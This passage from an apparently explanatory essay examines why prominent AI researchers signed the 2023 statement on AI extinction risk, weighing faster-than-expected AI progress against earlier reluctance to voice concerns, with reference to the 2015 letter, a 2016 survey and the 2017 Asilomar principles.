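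Russell and DeepMind's founders signed both the mild 2015 letter and the 2023 extinction statement, but they were already worried before 2015, so the overlap does not prove that signing the first prepared people to sign the second. LeCun also signed the 2015 letter, and he did not sign the 2023 statement.

The timing of the statement on extinction suggests that AI progress prompted it. Advocates had won much of their standing by 2019 and could have published the statement then if standing were all they lacked. They published it six months after ChatGPT's release, when, as the Associated Press reporter O'Brien wrote, a new generation of chatbots had intensified worries about AI.

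Several signatories say that the technology advanced faster than they had expected. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In 2019 Bengio called superintelligence very far off, but in 2025 he said that AI could surpass most people at most mental tasks "within just a few years". The signatory who wrote in Asia Times said that what was once science fiction had become "a concrete engineering goal". These accounts deserve some weight, although it is also more comfortable for signatories to say that they were surprised than to say that they had kept quiet.

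Some people had kept quiet about the risk. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the 2023 statement, in which the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". MIRI also believed that many people who knew about the danger had discussed it only with other insiders. The median researcher in the 2016 survey had anonymously given a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A researcher with that estimate could have signed the 2023 statement in 2016 without changing her mind, if someone had asked her and she had not worried about what her colleagues thought.

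Nobody tried such a statement earlier, so nobody knows how it would have been received. Soares's friend made the same point about SB 1047, warning that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. The closest thing to an early trial was the 2017 Asilomar principles, which mentioned existential risk. None of their best-known signatories seems to have suffered for it.
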